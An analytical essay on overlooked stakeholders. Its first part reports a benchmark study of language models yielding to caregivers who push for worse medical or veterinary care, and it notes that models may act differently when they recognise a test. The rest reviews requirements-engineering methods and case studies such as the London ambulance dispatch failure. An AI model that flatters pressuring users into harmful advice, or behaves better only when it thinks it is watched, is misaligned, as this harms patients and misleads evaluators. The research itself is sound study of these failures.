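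On this evidence, the models do not treat absent patients worse than patients who ask for themselves. But equal treatment is a weakness if the two speakers have different authority. A competent adult can usually refuse treatment, while a son's own preference gives him no right to refuse it for his mother. Under the American Medical Association's ethical guidance, which Mishra and colleagues cite, surrogates should follow the patient's known wishes or best interests. The researchers do not assume that the right recommendation depends on who is asking. The average may also hide real differences between models. GPT-5.6 Sol yielded more to the adult child, by 10.4 points, and Kimi K2.5 yielded more to the patient, by 16.7, though both confidence intervals just reach zero.

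The models seldom asked what the patient wanted, which is one way they could have treated the two speakers differently. The researchers examined one reply per conversation, either the first inappropriate one or the one at turn five. In conversations with a neutral caregiver, 2.4% of those replies asked about the patient's preferences or recommended checking them. The figure rose to 14.1% when the caregiver wanted the worse option, so pressure from a caregiver prompted some models to raise the patient's wishes. These figures probably understate how often models asked at some point in a conversation, because they don't count questions asked only in earlier replies.

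The model asked about the patient's wishes only slightly more often when the care stayed appropriate (17.5%) than when it failed (12.6%), and the confidence intervals overlap. Asking may therefore be a poor guide to whether the model will act on those wishes.

### The animal patients

The 150 veterinary cases involve patients who could not state a preference even if the model asked. The models did not consistently defer to caregivers more about animals than about people. In a version where every model continued the same conversations, a caregiver's preference for the worse option raised GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of inappropriate replies from 1.0% to 19.1% for animals, from 4.1% to 23.7% for children, and from 0.7% to 11.8% for older adults. Claude Sonnet 5 did worst on animals (4.4% to 37.7%), while GPT-5.6 Luna did best on them (0.9% to 10.8%).

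The judge rated the potential harm as severe in 34.9% to 42.6% of failures in veterinary care, depending on the model, compared with 8.9% to 18.4% for children and 4.2% to 21.1% for older adults. The difference could reflect the choice of cases rather than indifference to animals, since the rating describes how bad the consequence would be if it happened. The trainees did not review any veterinary conversations, so these ratings come only from the automatic judge.

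Pets are also among the animals that an assistant is most likely to treat well, because someone is asking about their health and veterinary guidance gives a standard for judging the reply. Nobody is asking about the health of the hedgehogs in Mill Lane, and no clinical guideline specifies how many seconds their safety is worth when the dispatcher wants the quickest route across the flower beds. Anyone writing a test for such questions must first decide how much the animal matters morally, so a high score would partly measure agreement with that decision.

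### What a good score shows

The neutral questions in CareDistance resemble an ordinary exam, and scores on them are a poor guide to behaviour under pressure. Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same, at 88.7% and 88.0%. When the caregiver asked follow-up questions without favouring any option, Claude Sonnet 5 switched its answer less often than Kimi K2.5, but when the caregiver wanted the worse option, it switched nearly twice as often. Multiplying each model's neutral score by the share of cases in which it did not switch under this pressure gives a rough overall success rate of 26% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 55% for Kimi K2.5.

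Even a perfect score on CareDistance would not show how a model treats people nobody has mentioned. Every conversation in the benchmark is about the patient and includes the patient's age, illness and circumstances. The dispatcher's question about the robots contains nothing about the residents, so a model can fail them just by answering it, without any pressure.

Language models have at least read a great deal about neighbours and noise, unlike the assistants in Yang and colleagues' grid worlds, which had no such knowledge to draw on. The difficulty is in using what they know. Some invented figures illustrate how far apart knowledge and action could be. Suppose researchers put a model through 100 versions of the dispatcher's problem:

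| What the researchers ask or observe | Times the model takes account of the residents |
|---|---|
| "Whom might these robots disturb at night?" | 95 |
| "Where should the robots wait?" The model mentions noise. | 40 |
| The same question. The model recommends somewhere quieter. | 25 |
| The model assigns the robots itself, after the dispatcher has asked for the fastest deliveries. | 10 |

A benchmark based only on the top question would give a score of 95%. Using the second row would also give too high a score, because a warning about noise does not help the residents if the plan still sends robots to their street. Similarly, Claude Sonnet 5 offered acid suppression despite warnings about it. The last row matters most for agents, AI systems that carry out tasks themselves, because a dispatcher can notice a problem when reading a plan but may never check where an agent has sent the robots.

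The provision about simulations in the revised Model Spec is relevant because agents often work in settings that resemble tests. An agent that mistook a real task for a test might disregard people outside the conversation whom it would otherwise have considered, and one that recognised a test might take more care than it would in real work. A good score is therefore better evidence of how a model behaves in real work if the model could not easily tell that it was being tested.

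### The case that general training is enough

OpenAI and Anthropic both rely on models to handle situations that no list covers. OpenAI argues that models need to understand human intentions and values to exercise good judgement when their instructions do not address a situation. If that works, a developer would not need to name the residents of Mill Lane, because a model that understood why people value sleep would take account of them unprompted.

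CareDistance offers some support for this view. Infants and dogs contribute no preference data, yet all but the weakest of the six models gave appropriate advice about the patient in at least 88% of cases when the caregiver asked neutrally. A group can evidently be absent from the preference data and still benefit from what a model learned elsewhere. A model can also resist pressure from the caregiver. In the eldercare comparison, Muse Spark's switch rate rose by only 5.6 points when the caregiver preferred the worse option, with a confidence interval that starts at zero.

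A model's general training, though, includes decades of writing by paediatricians and vets, who had already acted as surrogates for children and animals. This training probably protects a group best when someone has written at length about its interests. People have written a fair amount about the disturbance caused by traffic and barking dogs, and a model might well extend the idea to robots. A group that exists only because of a new technology, and is harmed in a way nobody has yet described, would be much harder to protect.

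For the cases about children, Mishra and colleagues also tried giving three models an explicit instruction. They said that the patient was the primary beneficiary of the models' advice, that a model should explain why an inappropriate request was inappropriate, and that warnings alone did not make such a request acceptable to grant. When the caregiver wanted the worse option, Claude Sonnet 5's switch rate fell from 64.8% to 48.4%. GPT-5.6 Sol's fell from 37.3% to 34.5%, which could be chance, but the improvement was clearer when the caregiver also adopted one of the five manners (40.1% to 32.4%). Qwen 3 8B improved little and did somewhat worse with neutral caregivers.

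The experiment cannot show which part of the instruction helped, or whether training on the same words would work better than adding them to a prompt. It also predates the revised Spec, so it did not test whether that revision improves OpenAI's models. Still, even with an instruction far more specific than "those affected", Claude Sonnet 5 gave way in almost half the cases. The instruction also named the beneficiary, which a developer can do only for a class that somebody has already thought of.

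## What does software engineering know about overlooked stakeholders?

Requirements engineers were dealing with overlooked stakeholders long before anyone trained a chatbot. Alexander (2005), in *A Taxonomy of Stakeholders*, argues that many troubles in industrial projects come less from failing to write requirements than from "a failure to perceive that specific stakeholders' viewpoints were relevant". Such projects then miss a whole group of requirements, typically those for situations involving the people they overlooked. Alexander offers this as an impression from practice and gives no figures, so the claim needs support from other sources.

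### Why requirements go missing in groups

A viewpoint here means how a system looks from one role, together with everything that role would require of it. In one of Alexander's examples, a developer assumes that the job is to design, write and test some software, while the purchaser also expects the developer to install it and train the staff. Neither has considered the work from an installer's or trainer's viewpoint, so the specification contains nothing about installation or training. Alexander expects a legal dispute.

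Overlooking a group of stakeholders differs from ordinary forgetfulness. Suppose a complete specification for the delivery robots would have 100 requirements, ten from each of ten groups. An engineer who forgets ten at random will usually omit one or two from each of several groups. The chance of omitting all ten of the Mill Lane residents' requirements is less than one in a trillion. An engineer who never thinks of the residents omits exactly those ten, including quiet hours, dimmer lights, clear doorways and someone to ring at four in the morning. Both specifications are 90% complete, but only the second leaves a group with no protection.

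The second engineer's mistake is also much harder to catch by reviewing the document. When requirements go missing at random, a customer may notice that no rule covers damaged parcels, and a mechanic may notice that none covers flat batteries. Reviewers can also infer gaps from the text, since a rule for customers who are at home suggests the need for one for customers who are out. When the residents are missing, each of the other nine groups can check its own ten requirements and find them all present. The residents would notice the gap, but they aren't there to read the document, and further reviews by the same nine groups will only make everyone more confident in it.

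A project loses less by overlooking a group when other people share that group's needs. If a nursing home near Mill Lane had already asked for quiet nights, the lane's residents would sleep better too. Lewellen, in *A comprehensive approach to identifying key stakeholders in complicated software ecosystems*, hypothesizes that engineers can gather comprehensive requirements without identifying every stakeholder. This is plausible where many stakeholders want similar things from connected products, but less so for a group that experiences a system in a way nobody else does.

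### A viaduct and an ambulance service

In a case Alexander describes as well known, English Heritage, a public body responsible for historic buildings, stopped a railway resignalling project the day before its launch because the work would have demolished a red-brick Victorian viaduct. It needed no knowledge of signals to do this, and an engineer who asked only who would operate or benefit from the new signals would not have thought of English Heritage. But Alexander tells the story in one sentence, with no date, place or source, so it is unclear whether the railway overlooked English Heritage or heard its objection and carried on. English Heritage also had the power to stop the work. A group without that power could have lost just as much, and the case might never have been recorded.

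The collapse of London's ambulance dispatch system in 1992 is much better documented. South West Thames Regional Health Authority's *Report of the Inquiry Into The London Ambulance Service* (1993) describes a service that carried over 5,000 patients a day and dispatched emergency ambulances using paper forms moved round the control room on a conveyor belt. Managers wanted a computer to track every ambulance and propose the nearest free one for each call. If that ambulance could arrive within 11 minutes, the person who answered the call would be able to send it immediately.

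The team that wrote the requirements included the manager of control room services, but ambulance crews had little involvement. The team also hardly consulted crews about a second document, which set out how they would have to work under the new system. The unions were partly at fault, because the team had invited their representatives to take part and they were at first reluctant to involve their members.

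The specification still looked complete. The inquiry found it very detailed and precise, and so prescriptive that suppliers had little room to add their own ideas. But ambulance crews might have questioned its assumptions. The system needed accurate information about each vehicle's location and status, which depended partly on crews pressing the right buttons in the right order. The inquiry thought that crews dealing with an emergency might fail to do so. Crews also had an established practice of sometimes taking a different vehicle from the one the computer had chosen. When they did, the software could only generate an error message for control room staff to sort out by hand.

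On 26 October 1992 the service put the whole of London on the new system and stopped keeping paper records as a backup. As the day got busier, the computer lost track of more and more ambulances. It sent several to one incident, or a distant one when a nearer one was free. Unresolved error messages generated further messages, which scrolled off the top of the screen before staff could read them. Callers rang back to ask where their ambulance was, and at the worst point callers waited an average of about ten minutes for an answer. According to the inquiry, though, the computer had not broken down that day, and overall "the system did what it had been designed to do". (It did crash on 4 November, because of a minor programming error.)

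The number of deaths is uncertain. *Safety failure*, an account of the collapse, mentions a belief that it caused about 20 deaths. The inquiry noted in February 1993 that no coroner's court had attributed a patient's death to a late ambulance.

The case partly fits Alexander's claim. Talking to crews early would probably have revealed several related requirements, such as tolerance for late button presses, a quick way to record a change of vehicle, and a limit on how far from base a crew could be at the end of a shift. When the project consulted ambulance staff about the terminals in their vehicles, it had to change the terminals' design and position. Alexander also warns that staff always adapt written procedures in practice, so an analyst has to ask the people who do the work.

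But managers knew that crews and ambulance stations often decided for themselves which vehicle to send. They considered this outdated and expected the computer to end it, which is closer to overruling a group than to overlooking it. Learning on Screen's *Don Page on the London Ambulance computer crash* (1993), a catalogue entry for a radio interview, records that Page, who led the inquiry, criticised managers for not listening to what staff had observed. A better search for stakeholders would not have made managers listen to staff.

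The project also had enough other faults to fail without this one. The service signed the main contract in August 1991 and planned to have everything running by 8 January 1992, although the project group had noted in its minutes that such work usually took about eighteen months. It accepted a bid of £937,463, about £700,000 below the next cheapest, which left the main software to a small firm that had never built anything similar. Nobody fully tested the system or worked out whether the radio network could carry the extra traffic. Staff training was patchy, and much of it came so early that people had forgotten it by the time they needed it. South West Thames Regional Health Authority's inquiry concluded that even the best staff relations would probably not have saved a system in that condition. The case therefore shows how leaving out a viewpoint can contribute to a failure, but not how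 much it contributed to this one.

### What surveys and defect logs can measure

Surveys cover many more projects in much less detail. Alexander and Robertson (2004), in *Understanding Project Sociology by Modeling Stakeholders*, asked 541 people in eight countries to choose their biggest problem with stakeholders. The most common answers were that stakeholders lacked the skill to take part in gathering requirements (38%) and that managers did not commit enough time or money (34%). Only 13% chose difficulty finding the right stakeholders. That figure ranged from 16 of 42 people in one Australian group to none of 18 in another, so the average may depend heavily on who took part.

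This might mean that engineers usually find the right people, but surveys of this kind measure how often engineers notice that someone is missing, which could be much less often than it happens. A team that had never thought of the residents of Mill Lane wouldn't complain about being unable to find them. It would choose a different answer, perhaps that its customers kept changing their minds.

NaPiRE, a series of surveys on the state of requirements engineering, asked about problems with requirements more generally. Respondents in Austria and Brazil mentioned incomplete or hidden requirements most often, according to *The State-of-Practice in Requirements Elicitation* (Palomares, Franch and colleagues, 2021). The answers indicate that practitioners often find gaps in their requirements, but they don't show how many of those gaps come from missing people, because stakeholders the team has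 already found can also leave things out.

Palomares and colleagues interviewed 24 practitioners at 12 Swedish companies. One practitioner said that stakeholders had taken some features for granted and never mentioned them, so the requirements for them were still missing at the end of the project. Ten reported that stakeholders had trouble understanding or explaining their needs. Only one said that selecting the right stakeholders had been a challenge.

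The same practitioners' accounts of who took part were less reassuring. Customers contributed directly to the requirements in 15 cases, but real end users did so in only two. Some interviewees said they didn't know who the users would be, or that there were too many of them. One system was for the entire population of Sweden. Users may have been left out partly because half of the companies mainly built products for a market instead of a particular client, and 12 companies in one country cannot represent the whole industry. Still, if projects rarely involve a system's users, they are unlikely to involve many of the people who are affected by it without using it.

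Defect records could in principle provide firmer evidence, because they count faults instead of opinions. By 26 October 1992, the London ambulance project had recorded 1,513 problems, 81 of them unresolved. The project had classed two of those 81 as likely to degrade the service severely, 44 as likely to reduce the quality of service to patients, and the rest as minor. These categories helped managers decide what to fix first, but they did not show whether a problem arose because the team had failed to consult someone. Even a "missing requirement" category would combine requirements that people forgot to mention with requirements of people nobody asked. And a group that never sees the software or hears about the project has no way to report a defect.

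To test Alexander's claim, researchers studying defects would need to trace each missing requirement to the role that would have supplied it, then check whether anyone in that role was consulted. The claim would gain support if the gaps clustered in roles that nobody had consulted, but forgetfulness would be a better explanation if they were spread evenly across roles.

### How little research tests the consequences

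Pacheco and Garcia (2012), in *A systematic literature review of stakeholder identification methods in requirements elicitation*, looked for research on the consequences of overlooking stakeholders. They collected more than 980 references, read about a quarter of them in full, and accepted 47 studies.

| Question | Studies that helped to answer it |
|---|---|
| What methods do engineers use to identify stakeholders? | 40 |
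| Which practices work well? | 16 |
| How does identifying the wrong stakeholders affect the quality of requirements? | 2 |
| Which aspects of identification should engineers improve? | 19 |

The two studies supporting the third answer appear to be international standards for software quality. A standard can define good software, but it doesn't measure what happens when a project leaves somebody out.

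Pacheco and Garcia instead argue mostly from definitions. A good specification should be correct, complete and consistent. If engineers include someone who has no real stake, they will probably record requirements that meet no real need. If they miss someone the project needs, the specification will be incomplete and may be inconsistent. This is reasonable, but it follows almost directly from what "complete" means, and it doesn't show how many requirements a project loses with each missing group or how often those requirements would have changed the design.

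The other studies do not fill the gap. Pacheco and Garcia class 90% of the 47 studies as empirical, but they accepted each study's description of its own method without checking it. They also report that most of the studies had not been validated, so they could not assess what difference the methods made. Their conclusion that correctly identifying stakeholders makes high-quality software possible may well be true, but the review contains very little evidence for it.

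Researchers have tested other parts of elicitation more thoroughly. Palomares and colleagues cite a 2018 review of 140 studies of elicitation techniques, 92% of which included some empirical assessment. But an experiment that compares interviews with workshops usually begins after someone has decided whom to invite, so it can measure how much the participants reveal but not what the project loses by leaving others out.

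Articles on stakeholders often point to high rates of project failure to show that the subject matters. Pacheco and Garcia cite the Standish Group, a consultancy whose CHAOS reports classify software projects as successes or failures, and suggest that better elicitation could dramatically improve the industry's record. Palomares and colleagues quote an industry claim that 80% of products lose money because of "wrongly set product objectives", though they present it only as a claim. Even if accurate, these figures would not measure how many projects failed because a stakeholder was overlooked.

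The CHAOS reports traditionally counted a project as a success if it finished on time, within budget and with the features its planners had specified. Critics object that this measures the accuracy of the original estimates as much as the quality of the work. It is an especially poor measure of harm to third parties. The delivery company's project would count as a success if it finished as planned without the company ever noticing the residents of Mill Lane, but not if the company noticed them halfway through and went over budget to enlarge the depot.

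## How do requirements engineers search for stakeholders, and how many do they miss?

Requirements engineers have several methods for finding overlooked stakeholders, but they have rarely measured how many people those methods miss. Pacheco and Garcia sorted 40 studies of the methods by what each study offers. Six only list possible stakeholders, 23 also look at how stakeholders interact, and 11 assess them, for example by priority or skill. Some of the studies don't cover how engineers would know whether they had found enough people.

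Lewellen later broke 15 published processes into 58 steps and found that most of the literature concentrates on one aim, such as finding the stakeholders with the most influence over the rest. The practitioners in the study believed that a project could identify all its key stakeholders with enough analysis and expert knowledge. But they tended to call stakeholders "key" if they had a large financial impact or deep technical knowledge, neither of which the residents of Mill Lane have.

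An engineer can look for stakeholders by starting with a list of typical roles, the people who already know the project, the system's effects, or the team's assumptions about whose interests the project should consider.

### Role templates

Alexander's onion model is a diagram of concentric rings with the product at the centre. Each ring contains slots, which are general classes of role that most projects are likely to have.

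| Circle | Slots | Who might fill them at the delivery company |
|---|---|---|
| The product | None, because it contains no people | (The robots and their planning software) |
| Our system | Normal operator, maintenance operator, operational support | Dispatchers, mechanics, trainers |
| The containing system | Functional beneficiary, purchaser, product champion, people responsible for connected systems | Customers, the managers who ordered the robots, the online shops that send in orders |
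| The wider environment | Negative stakeholder, regulator, developer, consultant, political beneficiary, financial beneficiary | Residents, the council, programmers, shareholders |

In *Stakeholders without Tears*, Alexander and Robertson describe how an engineer fills in the diagram. The engineer asks people in workshops or interviews what their roles are, writes each role into a slot, and then asks who might belong in the slots that are still empty. In their sample model, seven of the 11 slots are empty, and none of the five roles has a named person. An empty slot isn't always a mistake. For example, nobody maintains a distress flare, because a sailor fires it once and throws it away.

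The negative-stakeholder slot matters most for third parties. It covers any role that the product could harm in a way a court or regulator might recognise, and any role that might try to harm the product. Alexander's examples include householders near a planned railway, employees whose decisions "intelligent" software takes over, and hackers. A team that filled this slot carefully would have a good chance of thinking of Mill Lane.

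But checking for empty slots doesn't reveal slots that are only partly filled. If the delivery company's engineers list parcel thieves under negative stakeholders, the slot is no longer empty, and the diagram gives them no reason to look for anyone else. The people in this slot also have little in common, so finding some of them doesn't help much in finding the rest. Dispatchers can probably name most of the other people who operate the robots, but thinking of parcel thieves is unlikely to remind engineers of sleeping residents.

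Templates can also reflect the concerns of the people who wrote them. Alexander sorted the 37 roles in Volere, another well-known template, into the slots of the onion model. By that count, 25 are developers or consultants of some kind. Only two are negative stakeholders, "opponents of project/product" and "public opinion", and both seem to refer to people who already know enough about the project to object to it.

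Alexander and Robertson therefore recommend using more than one template, because people used to one can overlook a role that another immediately suggests. Volere also has its users identify what knowledge the project needs and who has it. If someone at the delivery company wondered who knows the streets at night, they might think of a street cleaner, who could describe Mill Lane at four in the morning.

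Alexander's onion model includes only people and organisations that can legally act like a person. Hedgehogs could be represented only by a surrogate, such as a conservation body with an interest in them. Alexander thinks requirements engineers can hardly avoid using surrogates but have neglected the risks. A paid panel of supposedly typical consumers may be unrepresentative. A soldier who helps to specify equipment for use in 25 years' time may be thinking of today's wars. Engineers who write other people's requirements may misunderstand the work or invent needs, and an official regulator may be remote from the people it protects.

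Alexander compares surrogates' reports to hearsay, because surrogates can say only what they believe somebody else wants. A surrogate may even be invented. Suzanne Robertson told Alexander about a team that made up a systems analyst called Erik, pinned up a photograph of him from an airline magazine, and "consulted" him whenever they were stuck. Erik helped the team finish, but engineers who invented a resident of Mill Lane would hear only the complaints they had already imagined.

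The evidence for the onion model comes mostly from its authors' experience. Alexander says the basic version often helps on projects, but reports no trial comparing teams that used it with teams that did not. Alexander also accepts that no classification of stakeholders can be complete, because new roles can always appear.

### Asking people whom else to ask

Lists of roles do not tell an engineer who the stakeholders in a particular system are. Sharp, Finkelstein and Galal (1999) made this criticism in *Stakeholder identification in the requirements engineering process* and proposed a way to find them. As Alexander describes it, the engineer starts with one contact, perhaps the project's sponsor, and asks who else to speak to. The engineer then asks each new person the same question, and stops when no new names come up or the new names are irrelevant.

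At the delivery company, a dispatcher might suggest a mechanic, who suggests the council officer responsible for pavements, who suggests the caretaker of some flats in Mill Lane. This can lead the company to the residents even if none of its staff had thought of them, as long as each person in the chain knows the next.

The best evidence on referral comes from a University College London (UCL) project that replaced several separate systems with a single card for access, library use and identification. The new system had about 30,000 users. In *StakeNet*, Lim, Quercia and Finkelstein (2010) asked the project's stakeholders to recommend others, built a network from the recommendations, and used it to work out who mattered most.

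Shape of Code's *Prioritizing project stakeholders using social network metrics* (2013), a blogger's reanalysis of the data, reports that the researchers began with 22 names and 28 roles. After four rounds they had 61 responses, which contained 127 names and 70 roles. For comparison, they compiled a reference list of 85 people from project documents and interviews with those involved.

Recall is the share of a reference list that a search finds. Lim and colleagues report high recall for both people and roles. Recall fell short of 100% because the reference list included some roles that nobody in the survey data filled. The survey data also included roles missing from the reference list. Even if referral had found all 85 people on the list, at least 42 of its 127 names would not have been on it. Some of those people may have had no stake in the card, and others may have been stakeholders the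 reference list missed. Recall can't distinguish between the two groups because it is calculated as if the reference list were correct.

StakeNet uncovered a critical role that the project had overlooked, and Lim and colleagues say this omission significantly affected the project's success. Somebody at UCL evidently knew about the role when the project team did not, so asking around can reveal an omission.

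Hindsight may have made the omitted role much easier to find. UCL had been using the card for two years when the study began. By then the omission had already caused trouble, and people who would never have mentioned the role at the start might have named it first. The documents and interviews behind the reference list also benefited from hindsight. A fairer test would run the referral before the design was settled, set the resulting list aside, and compare it years later with the people the system turned out to affect.

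Shape of Code ranked the study's roles with PageRank, a method for ranking web pages that here ranks people highly when other highly ranked people recommend them. The correlation with the reference ranking was 0.60, give or take about 0.2. The blogger had to remove every role that appeared on only one of the lists before calculating this, so the correlation measures only how well the lists agree on the order of the roles they share. The correlation isn't evidence that the search was complete, because a search that missed half the roles could still score well.

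The way the researchers asked may have mattered too. In a separate survey, they gave people a list of 50 names, some of them irrelevant, and asked which were stakeholders. Respondents could add names, but this produced only 76 names and 39 roles. A prepared list may discourage people from thinking of anyone else, although the two surveys also started from different sets of people.

Alexander considers referral sensible but slow, and expects it to reveal "only the stakeholders that everybody knows already". The overlooked role at UCL suggests that this is too strong, since one person who knows of a role can be enough. But a little arithmetic shows that the objection is still serious for obscure classes. Suppose each of 61 respondents independently has a probability $q$ of mentioning a class. The chance that nobody mentions it is

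$$(1-q)^{61}.$$

Referral misses the class about 4% of the time if $q$ is 5%, and 54% of the time if $q$ is 1%. If nobody would think of the class, further rounds make no difference. Real respondents also know one another and tend to think of the same people, which makes a miss more likely.

One remedy is to begin with a more varied group. *Stakeholder-driven research in the European Climate and Energy Modelling Forum* (2024) describes a project that combined referrals with online questionnaires advertised on LinkedIn and X. The LinkedIn posts alone drew 4,000 interactions. Advertising this way reaches people beyond the organisers' own contacts, but mainly those who use these platforms and want to attend a workshop, and someone in Mill Lane who has never heard of the robots has no reason to volunteer.

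*De-centering the (Traditional) User* (2025) suggests using referral for AI systems too. It advises evaluators of recommender systems to ask insiders about third parties, and to supplement the insiders' answers by reading about similar systems.

*StakeRare* (Lim and Finkelstein, 2012) predicts what stakeholders will want using collaborative filtering, the technique online shops use to suggest products that similar customers liked. This could help when a known stakeholder has no time to rate a hundred requirements. But the method needs at least a few ratings from each stakeholder, so it can't predict what a class of stakeholders wants if nobody has found that class.

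### Reasoning from effects

An engineer can also start from what a system does and work out whom it affects. In value-sensitive design, which Batya Friedman and colleagues developed from the 1990s, designers list both direct stakeholders, who interact with a technology, and indirect ones, who are only affected by it, and consider how it could help or harm each. They then study what those people value and which design features support or obstruct those values. Friedman and colleagues give the example of computerised medical records, whose designers paid attention to the doctors, nurses and insurers who used them, but too little to the patients whose privacy was at risk.

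One of their studies, published in 2006, examined a camera that showed a university plaza live on a large screen in an office. People in the office were the direct stakeholders, and people crossing the plaza were the indirect ones. The researchers surveyed 750 people in the plaza and interviewed another 120, some as watchers and some as the watched. Most thought people should have at least some privacy even in a public place, and more women than men had concerns. A designer who asked only the office workers would not have heard from the people being filmed. The difference between men and women also suggests that one person could not have represented everyone crossing the plaza.

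Indirect stakeholders can be very numerous, so Friedman and colleagues suggest giving priority to those whom the technology affects strongly and to large groups whom it affects somewhat. Projects have practical reasons for such limits. According to slides from INCOSE, the International Council on Systems Engineering, a project can hardly make progress with many stakeholders who all have equal rights. But designers must already have some idea of the technology's effects to decide whom it affects strongly. A team that thinks of the robots as quiet will not consider sleep, so it will not count the thirty people in Mill Lane as strongly affected, and they are too few to count as a large group.

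STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, works backwards from harm. An analyst first lists the losses that stakeholders would find unacceptable, such as deaths, injuries or pollution, and then the hazards, meaning the states of the system that could lead to those losses. Next, the analyst draws a diagram showing who or what controls each part of the system and the feedback each controller receives. For each command, the analyst considers whether it could be dangerous to give it, withhold it, give it at the wrong time, or stop it too soon or too late. Finally, the analyst works out why the controller might make that mistake.

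Suppose the delivery company lists "someone loses sleep" among its losses. The hazard is a robot making noise within earshot of a bedroom at night. The planning software tells the robots where to wait and receives their positions, battery levels and deliveries, but no information about noise. The command "wait in Mill Lane" is dangerous at midnight, and more so if it lasts for hours. The software makes this mistake because its road map doesn't show bedrooms.

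Unlike a name on a list, this shows the company which command causes the harm and what information the software lacks. It also covers everyone within earshot, including people nobody has identified individually. But the words "at night" leave out a nurse who works nights and sleeps during the day.

STPA is especially useful when everyone agrees on the loss but does not see how it could happen. Any analyst of Uber's test car would have listed a pedestrian's death as a loss, and STPA would then have required them to consider when suppressing braking for a second might be dangerous. The method helps much less when the loss itself is missing from the list. If the delivery company lists only injuries, damaged parcels and bad publicity, its engineers can complete every step carefully and still conclude that waiting in Mill Lane is safe. The losses come from the stakeholders, so an incomplete list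 of stakeholders limits every later step.

Leveson and colleagues report that STPA has found dangerous scenarios that older methods missed, many involving software that worked as designed. Those comparisons cover how known losses can occur, but they don't measure how often analysts omit a class of people when listing the losses. The case studies of value-sensitive design don't measure this either, because they have no complete list of affected people to compare with.

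### Questioning the boundary

Every project team decides what counts as relevant, often without discussing it. The planner Werner Ulrich proposed critical systems heuristics in the 1980s to make those decisions explicit. The method consists of twelve questions about a plan's sources of motivation, power, knowledge and legitimacy. People answer each question twice, once for how things are and once for how they ought to be. The table adapts one question of each type to the delivery company.

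| Source | Question | How things are | How they ought to be, in one view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Whose interests does the plan serve? | The company's and its customers' | Those of people along the routes as well |
| Power | Who can change the measure of success? | The operations manager | The manager, after consulting the council |
| Knowledge | Whose expertise counts? | The engineers' and dispatchers' | Also that of people who know the streets at night |
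| Legitimacy | Who speaks for those who are affected but not involved? | Nobody | A resident, and somebody for the hedgehogs |

The question about legitimacy has an advantage over a list of roles, because a team can learn from it without being able to name the people it has left out. If the answer is "nobody", the team knows that it has no protection against overlooking outsiders. Ulrich explicitly includes those who cannot speak for themselves, such as future generations and nature.

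The questions also give outsiders a way to challenge experts. Ulrich argued that technical expertise doesn't give anyone special authority to decide where a boundary should lie. A resident of Mill Lane doesn't need to understand route planning to point out that the company has treated its neighbours' sleep as somebody else's problem. Such a challenge could expose deliberate exclusion as well as omission, because the managers would have to defend the boundary or move it.

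But it's easy to answer the questions badly. The delivery company could say that the council speaks for the residents, without checking whether anyone at the council knows where the robots wait. The people who answer are usually those already involved in the project, and their idea of how things ought to be may be as narrow as their description of how things are. Residents can't correct them until they find out that the plan exists.

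The published evidence is mostly case studies in which people describe what the questions brought up. These studies show that the questions can lead to useful arguments, but they do not measure how many affected classes a group fails to mention.

### A careful search inside one company

Combining methods should help, but even a thorough process can still focus on people close to the project. *When Stakeholder-centric Requirements Engineering is Not Enough* (Karper, Tamburri and colleagues, 2026) describes an action research study, in which the researchers took part in the work they were studying. They worked with a multinational energy company that wanted to replace its old software for reporting on fuel use, emissions and heat production.

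They used published stakeholder categories, along with practices from Pacheco and Garcia's review, to look for stakeholders. They began with the organisation of the team responsible for the reports, assigned its members to categories, and discussed the result with the team's managers. The managers' comments led them to add four technical roles from outside the team, including a solution architect and the manager of the old system. The final list had 14 entries.

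All 14 appear to be the company's own reporting, data, technical and management roles. The list has no entry for the plant operators and government bodies that also receive the reports, or for the external auditors who need to be able to check them. It also omits plant technicians, although a way to collect their manual inputs was one of the needs that came up in the interviews. Managers may have represented these people adequately, but the study did not set out to test this. It still illustrates how a search that starts from an organisation chart, and checks the result with managers, tends to find people on that chart.

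Karper and colleagues interviewed the stakeholders, grouped their answers into 40 themes, and discussed the themes with all 14 stakeholders in three rounds until they reached a consensus. They then wrote 105 requirements and used a questionnaire to ask stakeholders whether they understood each one, whether it met a need from their perspective, and whether the old system already satisfied it. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when everyone agrees and about 0 when agreement is no better than chance.

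| Judgement | Alpha | Requirements on which every rater gave a favourable answer | Requirements on which a majority did |
|---|---|---|---|
| I understand it | 0.94 | 80% | 100% |
| It meets a need | 0.90 | 66% | 100% |
| The old system already does it | 0.45 | 0% | 50% |

The participants agreed about what they wanted from the new system, but they had only partial and conflicting knowledge of what the old one did, even though it was their own software. A search that relies on insiders may therefore miss stakeholders, because insiders need to know what a system does to name the people it affects.

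The high scores at the top of the table don't measure whether stakeholders are missing. Respondents answered questions about needs from their own perspective, so a plant technician's need could be absent from all 105 requirements without lowering the score.

Participation also shrank as the work went on. Swedish users and one of the three managers did not respond when asked to set priorities. The researchers had told people that they would take silence to mean that colleagues' answers represented them well enough. One German user had gathered opinions from German colleagues, so the researchers counted that person's ratings four times to balance four Dutch participants. They then dropped every requirement that fewer than half of the votes rated as a "must" or a "should", which left 56. The weighting was a reasonable way to balance the two countries, but it could not help the Swedish users,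 who had given no ratings. A need that mattered only to them could have been dropped at this stage even though the researchers knew who they were.

Karper and colleagues conclude that consulting stakeholders is necessary but not sufficient. They recommend comparing what people say with evidence from the system itself, such as logs, documents and code. They were concerned with the old system's functions, but the same evidence might also reveal stakeholders. The delivery company's logs, for example, would record forty robots stopping in Mill Lane every night, and an engineer who checked a map would see that the street has houses.

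### Estimating who is still missing

An engineer who has used several methods still needs to decide when to stop. Software engineers face the same problem when they inspect a document for defects, and some have borrowed a method called capture–recapture from biologists who count animals. A biologist catches some fish, marks them, puts them back and later catches some more. If most of the second catch is marked, the first catch probably included most of the fish in the lake. In a software inspection, two people look for defects independently, and the defects that both find serve as the marked fish.

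It could work for stakeholders too. Suppose one team at the delivery company lists 20 affected classes, another lists 15, and 10 classes appear on both lists. The first team found 10 of the second team's 15 classes, or two thirds. If it found two thirds of all the classes as well, then its 20 are two thirds of the total, which must be 30. In general, with lists of length $n_1$ and $n_2$ and $m$ classes in common, the estimated total is

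$$\hat N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m} = \frac{20 \times 15}{10} = 30.$$

Together the teams have listed $20 + 15 - 10 = 25$ different classes, so the estimate suggests that both teams missed five more. The estimate is rough because the lists are so short. With a standard margin of error, the total could be as high as about 36, or the teams may already have found everyone.

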